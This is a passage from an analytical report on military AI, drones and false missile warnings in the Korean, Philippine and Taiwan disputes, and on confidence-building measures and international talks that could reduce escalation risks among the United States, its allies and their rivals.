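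Most importantly, the drones had no pilots who could be captured. When the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, it captured the pilot, which destroyed Washington's cover story within days. North Korea had only wreckage to show, so Seoul could refuse to comment for months. Yoon could have ordered crewed flights over Pyongyang instead, but he would have needed willing pilots and an explanation ready in case North Korea captured one and showed the pilot on television.

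None of this required AI, and nothing in the reported rulings suggests that software chose a route or a target. AI could make a similar operation easier to hide from people who might object, since one trusted officer could run many drones without a large unit, but nobody has shown that this has happened.

The United States could have been drawn into a war that began because a South Korean president wanted to suppress his opponents at home. This would have been entrapment in the strict sense, not just entanglement. The 1953 treaty between the two countries covers an external armed attack, and a North Korean strike on a South Korean base would have been one, even if Seoul had provoked it. About 28,500 American troops were also in the country.

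The United States also had a check on the flights, which South Korea seems to have avoided. An American general heads the UN Command, which supervises the 1953 armistice between the two Koreas, and prosecutors accused the drone commander of launching the flights without seeking the UN Command's approval. The reported findings give no sign that Yoon acted because he trusted American protection, so the case is poor evidence of moral hazard. It does show that a patron's formal say over an ally's operations has little effect if the ally keeps them secret, and a dozen small drones are easier to hide than a squadron of jets.

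### The exchange of 2022

On 26 December 2022, five North Korean drones flew into the South, and one entered the no-fly zone around the presidential office in Seoul. South Korea sent up fighter jets, attack helicopters and light attack aircraft. A helicopter fired about 100 rounds, but South Korea shot down none of the drones, according to Asia Business Daily's *Joint Chiefs Chairman Admitting Operation Failure*. The South's Joint Chiefs of Staff (JCS) also sent drones into the North, as Asia Business Daily's *JCS* reports.

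In January 2023 the American-led UN Command found that both Koreas had violated the armistice by sending drones into each other's airspace. It did not object to the South shooting at intruders over its own territory. Officials in Seoul therefore knew, well before the Pyongyang flights, that the Command considered such flights a breach even when they were a response to North Korean flights.

The 2022 incursion also helped to produce the aircraft used in 2024. Within weeks, the president's office ordered the development of cheap drones, and by July 2023 the drone command was asking for 86 of them. The failure of air defence had led the government to buy drones that could cross the border, as well as better defences against incoming ones. The two purchases affect an ally differently. Software that helps a crew find and hit a small drone over Seoul carries little risk for Washington, since shooting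 it down kills no pilot and the armistice permits it.

Neither exchange led to shooting between the two sides, but that is only weak evidence that the risk was low. If each had a one in ten chance of leading to an armed clash, there would still have been an 81 per cent chance that neither did.

### How a false missile warning would spread

Japan, South Korea and the United States have shared warning data on North Korean missiles in real time since December 2023. The sharing helps because South Korean radars are close enough to detect a missile soon after launch, while the Earth's curvature hides it from Japanese ground radars until it climbs high enough. Japan's radars are better placed to track it over the sea. Because Japan and South Korea are not allied with each other, the data pass through American systems.

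*Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) describes how a warning would probably travel. Radars and satellites detect a launch, automated processing merges their data, and data links and command networks carry the result to a decision-maker. Each layer saves time but also gives an intruder another place to interfere.

Suppose an intruder corrupts the data from one satellite ground station, so that the processing software registers a launch that never happened. The link sends the warning to Tokyo and Seoul. An officer in Tokyo checks with Seoul, which confirms that it has a warning too. The confirmation adds no evidence, because both warnings come from the same bad data.

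Suppose the officer starts by thinking that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attack is under way, and that a warning is 100 times more likely during an attack than otherwise. One warning raises the chance to about 9 per cent. If the officer mistakenly treats Seoul's confirmation as a second, independent warning, the chance appears to be about 91 per cent.

| What the officer counts | Apparent chance of an attack |
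|---|---|
| No warning | 0.1% |
| One warning | 9% |
| The same warning, counted twice | 91% |

The remedy is to label each warning with the sensor it came from, so that the officer can check whether any South Korean radar has detected the missile. The officer can do this in seconds if the network carries the label, but finding out by telephone may take too long.

The officer's response matters more than the error. Firing an interceptor at a missile that does not exist wastes an expensive weapon but harms nobody, so this mistake is safer than misidentifying an aircraft. Waiting a few minutes also reveals the error, because no missile lands. In April 2023 the Japanese government told people in Hokkaido to take shelter from a North Korean missile and soon withdrew the warning. The false alarm frightened people but did not lead to fighting.

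The serious danger is that a false report of a missile salvo might seem to justify a strike on North Korea's launchers. South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles on the ground if an attack looks imminent, and in 2022 Japan decided to acquire weapons that could reach launch sites. Even a milder precaution, such as dispersing aircraft, could look to Pyongyang like preparation for an attack. The link between South Korea, Japan and the United States carries warnings, not orders to fire, so each government would still decide for itself, using data it had not checked.

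Ariga adds that even unconvincing interference can do harm. Commanders who cannot tell a fault from an attack on their network may stop trusting the warnings, including the real ones. Japan's upgraded Type 12 anti-ship missile raises a related problem. It can receive new target data by satellite in flight, so bad data could send it towards the wrong ship.

Ariga also argues that frequent missile tests and constant high readiness make people more likely to mistake a false alert for the start of a strike. But frequent tests could also have the opposite effect. The crews who watch for North Korea's missiles have seen many launches that turned out not to be attacks, which should make them slower to assume the worst. They would have less experience with several missiles rising at once, so an intruder would do better to imitate that.

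### The Philippines and an empty boat

The Philippine navy keeps a few marines on the *Sierra Madre*, a rusting ship that it ran aground on Second Thomas Shoal in 1999. China claims the shoal and has often blocked the boats that supply the marines. In June 2024 the Chinese coast guard boarded Philippine boats, and a Filipino sailor lost a thumb.

The Philippines' 1951 treaty with the United States covers an armed attack on its forces, public vessels or aircraft in the Pacific. The two governments' 2023 guidelines apply this to the whole South China Sea and to coast guards. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. said in May 2024 that killing a Filipino through a wilful act would come very close to an act of war. Manila did not invoke the treaty when a sailor was injured a few weeks later.

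The Philippines has since received small uncrewed boats from the United States. If it sent one to the shoal and a Chinese ship sank it, Manila could argue that China had attacked a public vessel. Washington could answer that a collision with an empty boat was not an armed attack. The treaty does not settle the question, since its drafters did not have such boats in mind. Marcos's own threshold, the killing of a Filipino, would not apply either, because the boat would have no crew.

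Past behaviour and the drone-loss wargames suggest that such an incident would stay small. In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew seized an American underwater glider off the Philippines, and China returned it within days. But China may conclude that sinking uncrewed supply boats is safe and do it every time, until Manila has to send sailors again or give up the ship. Manila would then see an American refusal to act over the first boat as the beginning of abandonment.

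A worse case would be a US-supplied Philippine boat that steered itself into a Chinese cutter and killed someone, making China the injured party. This is a projection, since people steer these boats in most circumstances. The experts who tested safety rules in a South China Sea wargame would have wanted to prevent such a collision.

### Taiwan, without a treaty

Taiwan has had no defence treaty with the United States since 1980, and it is not part of the missile-warning link. Ariga notes that Taiwan has no formal multilateral channel for dealing with risks from new military technology because it is outside the American alliances in the region. If Taiwan's air defences shot down a Chinese aircraft by mistake, Taipei could call Washington, but Japan, whose nearest island is about 110 kilometres away, would have no agreed procedure for learning what had happened.

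No treaty commits other countries to defend Taiwan, so on paper it has limited ability to draw them into a conflict. But an accident that killed Chinese pilots might lead China to impose a blockade, and the United States would then have to decide whether to defend Taiwan, a decision its policy of ambiguity was designed to put off.

Chinese software could weaken the American policy of strategic ambiguity over Taiwan, which works only while Beijing is unsure whether the United States would fight. Cronin, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Lead to War?*, worries that Chinese planners could come to rely on a model meant to predict American decisions and stop believing American warnings. Cronin also grants that a model could have the opposite effect if it gave them an accurate picture of the danger. The first possibility seems the greater worry, because a model would have few real crises over Taiwan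 to learn from, and an American president may not know beforehand what he or she would do.

### Who fears what

Governments seldom describe their fears about an ally openly, but their treaties and geography make some of them plain.

| Ally | Treaty with the United States | Fear in its own dispute | Fear in a war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1953 | Abandonment, if North Korea attacks | Entrapment, through American troops on its soil |
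| Japan | 1960 | Abandonment over the Senkaku Islands | Entrapment, through American bases |
| Philippines | 1951 | Abandonment at Second Thomas Shoal | Entrapment, through bases in northern Luzon |
| Taiwan | None | Abandonment | The same, since the war would be its own |

Seoul and Tokyo have both sought protection against being drawn into a war by the United States. In 2006 the United States said it respected South Korea's position that it should not be involved in a regional conflict against the will of its people. Under a 1960 understanding, Washington must consult Japan before launching combat operations from bases there, unless Japan itself is under attack.

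Japan's government thinks it has its own interests in a war over Taiwan, so entrapment only partly describes its position. In November 2025 the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese use of force against Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, which is the legal condition for Japan to fight alongside an ally. The Philippines risks both abandonment and entrapment. It wants a firm American promise at the shoal, but in 2023 it opened more bases to American forces, including three in the part of Luzon that faces Taiwan, which could draw it into a war there.

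Sharing sensor data could upset these arrangements even if no treaty changed. The warning link covers North Korean missiles. If the three governments extended it to Chinese missiles, South Korean radars could help protect American ships in a war over Taiwan, which would give Beijing a reason to attack the radars. Consultation before each combat operation would not prevent this, because the data would already be flowing. Seoul would have to set the link's limits in peacetime, and refusing to extend it might make Washington question how much South Korea was worth defending.

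### Where AI already plays a part

The documented uses of AI in the region are modest. South Korea has software that monitors footage from its frontline cameras. Cronin cites research that found North Korea using machine learning to simulate artillery fire. He also cites a December 2023 paper in which Chinese military researchers described experiments in using commercial chatbots to outwit an opponent. Neither shows that commanders rely on the results. Most of the command software Japan has requested is still on order.

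According to Ariga, most of the integration that governments have made public consists of data links, such as those for missile warnings and the Type 12. These links can spread a false warning whether or not a classifier produced it. The uses of AI that would matter most in a crisis, such as software that alerts a president to an attack within seconds, are still only projected. The same is true of quantum computers breaking the encryption that protects the links.

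Ariga nevertheless points out that crisis stability depends as much on where governments think a rival's technology is heading as on what it can do now. The CSIS wargame gives this some support, since players who knew less about a rival's AI retaliated more forcefully in the last round. North Korea reveals almost nothing about its military software and has no military dialogue with the United States where it could explain it, so Washington and Seoul would have to guess about that software in a crisis.

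## Which rules and agreements could lower the risks?

No single rule covers every risk. Requiring a person to approve each shot may prevent an airliner from being shot down by mistake, but it does not stop a president who wants a border clash. The table lists the main measures and the risk each one addresses.

| Measure | Risk it addresses | Main cost | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate peacetime and wartime settings | False alarms among harmless traffic | A late switch helps a surprise attacker | Failed on a Patriot in 2003 |
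| Limits on zones and targets | Shooting down a crewed aircraft | An enemy can exploit the limits | Common in air defence |
| Logs of each engagement | Mistaking an accident for an attack | Reveals what sensors can see | Helped explain the *Vincennes* case |
| Authority to fire agreed in advance | Delay, and fear of abandonment | Allies lose their say on the night | In force over the Baltic states |
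| Duty to consult before crossing a border | Entrapment | Less secrecy and independence | Seoul evaded a similar check in 2024 |
| Joint testing | Allies making the same mistake together | Slower updates | Mostly a proposal for AI |
| Hotline | Reprisal after an accident | Very little | India and Pakistan used one in 2025 |
| Incidents agreement | Machines setting each other off | Rivals may push cautious craft around | At sea since 1972, not for autonomous craft |
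| No-fly zone | Too little time to identify an intruder | Less reconnaissance | Korea, 2018 to 2023 |

### Settings, limits and logs

Armed forces can adopt the simplest measures on their own. An air defence battery can stay in a setting where a person approves each shot until a named commander switches it to automatic fire. A government that fears a surprise attack will be tempted to switch early and stay there, so the automatic setting should expire after, say, 12 hours unless the commander renews it. It must also be hard to switch to automatic fire by accident. In 2003, Patriot launchers shot down an American jet after an officer ordered only that they be made "ready".

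Limits on targets may matter even more than the setting. In the earlier example of a raid with 800 hostile objects and 200 harmless ones, automatic fire would hit about 2 of the harmless ones. Suppose that waiting for a person's approval would spare those 2 but let through an extra 5 per cent of the hostile objects, or 40. If shooting down a harmless aircraft is as bad as letting 100 drones through, the 2 mistakes are as bad as letting 200 through, so human approval is better even during a raid. But if the battery may fire automatically only at objects too small to carry a person, each mistake is about as bad as letting one drone through, and automatic fire is better because it stops 40 more drones. Crews would still approve shots at anything larger. An enemy could respond by using bigger aircraft, but it would have fewer of them.

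Logs can help show who fired a mistaken shot and why, though they cannot prevent one. A state may be reluctant to share them because they can reveal how well its radar works. It could first publish only a cryptographic fingerprint of the log within an hour, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file. If the state later showed the log to an investigator, the investigator could use the code to confirm that nobody had changed the log since the code was published.

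### Does Pakistan build restraint into its machines?

*Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture* (Ahmed, Yaakub and Javed, 2026) argues that a middle power can build caution into its systems without publishing a doctrine. The 15 Pakistani officers, engineers, academics and advisers interviewed for the paper described checks that deliberately slow a system down, confidence thresholds below which a person must decide, geographic limits on where software may act, and a way to abort. An engineer at Pakistan's military AI centre called this "purposeful friction". The paper attributes this caution to Pakistan's expectation that it will be punished for its mistakes, as it was with sanctions over its nuclear programme, whereas great powers survive theirs.

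These are sensible design choices, but the evidence that Pakistan has made them is thin. All the interviewees came from Pakistani institutions, the researchers found them through referrals, and nobody examined a system or measured a delay. The source given for the claim that Pakistan has made delay a doctrine is the procurement manual of India's defence research agency. Several of the most important interviews took place on 10 and 11 May 2025, the day India and Pakistan agreed a ceasefire and the day after, when Pakistani officers had good reason to present their side as the restrained one.

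In the study's main example, which comes from that fighting, interviewees said that Pakistan held its fire against Indian drones while its built-in delays ran, then shot down more than 70. Crews might equally have waited to identify the drones or to avoid revealing their radars. Records of how long each engagement took, and what delayed it, could distinguish between these explanations. The study also counts the 2011 attack on Pakistani soldiers at Salala as an error by autonomous systems, although American aircrews carried it out. The sanctions it mentions punished a deliberate nuclear programme, and it names no middle power punished for a software error.

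Ahmed and colleagues recommend that India and Pakistan tell each other about their tests and the length of their built-in delays, so that neither mistakes restraint for weakness. However, an attacker would then know how long it has. In 30 seconds, a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 1.5 kilometres, which a defender can usually accept, but a cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 7.5 kilometres.

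### What allies can settle beforehand

Allies' systems need a common way to recognise friendly aircraft. Jets identify themselves with coded signals, but these worked badly in the 2003 Iraq war, and small drones often don't send them. Allies could instead share flight plans for their own drones, but if the plans leaked, an enemy could use them to intercept the drones.

Agreeing in advance on who may fire goes further. NATO has done this for the jets that patrol the Baltic states. The 32 governments have time to reach consensus before an incident, and a commander can then act in seconds when one happens. But the governments have to decide how to treat a type of object without knowing the circumstances in which it will appear. If an intruder arrives on the day that peace talks open, an ally that would have urged patience has no chance to do so. Allies can keep some control by limiting the authority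 to uncrewed objects inside their own airspace and making it lapse unless they renew it.

A duty to consult before sending uncrewed systems across a border is meant to reduce the risk of entrapment. It would bind only those who report their flights, and South Korea seems to have kept its 2024 missions over Pyongyang from the UN Command. The Institute for the Study of War's *Korean Peninsula Update, April 7, 2026* (2026) describes a later case in which three South Korean civilians, an intelligence service employee and two serving officers allegedly sent drones into the North four times between September 2025 and January 2026. President Lee Jae Myung expressed regret on 6 April, and Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, responded favourably the same day. A patron could enforce the duty by supplying drones that need a code from both governments to cross a border. But the ally would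 lose some independence, and it could still buy cheap drones elsewhere.

Joint testing addresses the danger that allies running the same software will all make the same mistake at once. If a classifier makes no mistakes on *n* recordings, testers can be 95 per cent sure only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it misreads fewer than one harmless aircraft in 10,000, they need about 30,000 recordings of harmless aircraft without an error. Even a small state at peace can collect that many, because harmless traffic is plentiful, but recordings of attacks are harder to collect and allies would have to pool them. Testing also slows updates, and in the Iran war Emirati engineers were installing retrained models within 18 hours. Testing each new version on a fixed library of recordings of airliners and light aircraft would take far less time than a full trial.

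### Agreements with the adversary

Hotlines are cheap and can help keep an accident from becoming a war. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and in May 2025 the Indian and Pakistani military chiefs of operations agreed their ceasefire by telephone. A call can't stop a battery that fires within six seconds, but officials can use one to explain the shot before the other side retaliates, which is the point at which past accidents stopped short of war. This only works if the other side answers, and North Korea stopped answering the South's calls in April 2023.

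The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement was meant to prevent dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft, which had spent years shadowing one another, staging mock attacks and sometimes colliding. It required commanders to keep clear of the other side's formations, use agreed signals and stop aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at passing ships. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. Neither side had to give up any weapons, and each could check the other's compliance by watching.

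In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. This kind of agreement suits them because a rival can see how close a boat comes but not whether software is steering it. A ban on using targeting radar at close range, for example, would help to stop a patrol drone and a rival's boat from provoking each other. Uncrewed craft would also need markings, a signal they must obey and a contact who can recall them.

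The weakness of programming a craft to give way is that it invites bullying. China could push such boats away from a disputed shoal every day without damaging anything. Middle powers can still negotiate agreements without waiting for their patrons. Britain, Norway and Japan each signed an incidents-at-sea agreement with Moscow after the United States did.

### The Korean no-fly zone

The two Koreas agreed on a no-fly zone in September 2018 as part of a wider military pact. It extended 10 to 40 kilometres on each side of the border, depending on the type of aircraft, according to Asia Business Daily's *If the September 19 Inter-Korean Military Agreement is Abandoned*. A drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes three to 13 minutes to cross that distance, which gives a crew time to identify it. With no legitimate flights in the zone, software also has fewer harmless objects to misidentify.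 The rest of the pact dealt with things that each side could see. At sea, for example, the two sides covered the barrels of naval guns and coastal artillery, according to The Standard's *South Korea to restore pact curbing military activity on North Korean border*.

The zone weakened early warning. A 2018 Carnegie Endowment analysis argued that aerial monitoring was perhaps the most important way to watch such a mountainous, forested area, and that the zone presumably restricted air support for American troops based inside it. The agreement also failed to stop the flights it banned, and both Koreas sent drones across the border in December 2022.

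After North Korea launched a spy satellite in November 2023, Seoul suspended the no-fly clause of the two countries' military pact, and the North then abandoned the whole pact, according to Asia News Network's *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone*. In February 2026 President Lee Jae-myung's government announced that it would restore the zone without waiting for the North. Days later a senior foreign ministry official said that the United States had not agreed, according to Financial News' *U.S. has not agreed to restoring inter-Korean no-fly zone* (2026). Seoul can hardly go ahead alone, because the American general who commands US forces in Korea also heads the UN Command, and the zone would affect American reconnaissance flights. Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026) reports that Seoul referred the issue to its national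 security office after US forces declined to cooperate.

No public announcement since then indicates that the zone is back in force, and conditions on the border have worsened. Seoul blamed North Korean mines for an explosion on 21 September that injured three of its service members. *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute* (Yi, 2026) reports that Lee still promised practical steps to reduce tension. A new zone would need an agreed line to measure from, but *Seoul must defend its understanding of border with North Korea, ex-general says* (Park, 2026) reports that a retired general who had negotiated with the North said in November that the two sides no longer recognise the same land border.

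This reverses the usual worry about entrapment, because South Korea wanted to calm North Korea and the need for US consent was an obstacle. Washington had a reasonable military objection, since the zone would bind only the South while the North could keep flying.

### What middle powers gained from worldwide talks

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration is voluntary and asks states for much the same internal measures as those above, such as testing, training against automation bias and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves. The United States has since suspended its work on the declaration, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Endorsing states can still follow it, but they no longer have U.S. help.

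Middle powers started a parallel series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Netherlands hosted the first in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn report in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* that about 60 countries endorsed the document from each of those summits, but only 35 endorsed the one from A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The United States and China did not endorse it, and China had also declined in 2024. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that countries unsure of their standing with Washington hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. They advise middle powers to carry on anyway and to take over some of the training that the American declaration used to support. Kenya will host the next summit in April 2027.

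The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the obstacle to agreement a "prisoner's dilemma", according to Newswav's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI*. Each state would be safer if all of them showed restraint, but each fears being the only one to do so. The dilemma applies to measures that slow a state's response, such as requiring human approval to shoot down missiles, but much less to testing, logs and expiring settings, which protect its own pilots and airliners whatever its enemy does. Middle powers could adopt those protections now, even without a summit document.

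Small and middle powers have had more success getting military AI onto the United Nations' agenda. A Dutch and South Korean resolution passed in committee by 166 votes to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed (Arms Control Association, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). It led to talks in Geneva in June 2026, which the United States did not attend. Proposals there ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to exchanges of information, and the Arms Control Association (2026) reports that participants reached no consensus.

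The largest step came in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, told a group of government experts to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be binding. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had led the push for a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to negotiating one. But the parties decide by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing law was enough. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate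 to negotiate binding rules.

Small and middle powers therefore gained a drafting process with a deadline, but no commitment from the states that guarantee or threaten their security. The draft may also matter less to alliances than to the laws of war. It covers weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, whereas people flew the drones over Pyongyang and fired the missiles over Kuwait. An air defence battery set to fire automatically might fall within the definition, so states that depend on such batteries will want the text to allow them, perhaps with limits on zones, targets and time. When the experts finish in 2028, any one of the 128 parties will still be able to block a binding protocol.
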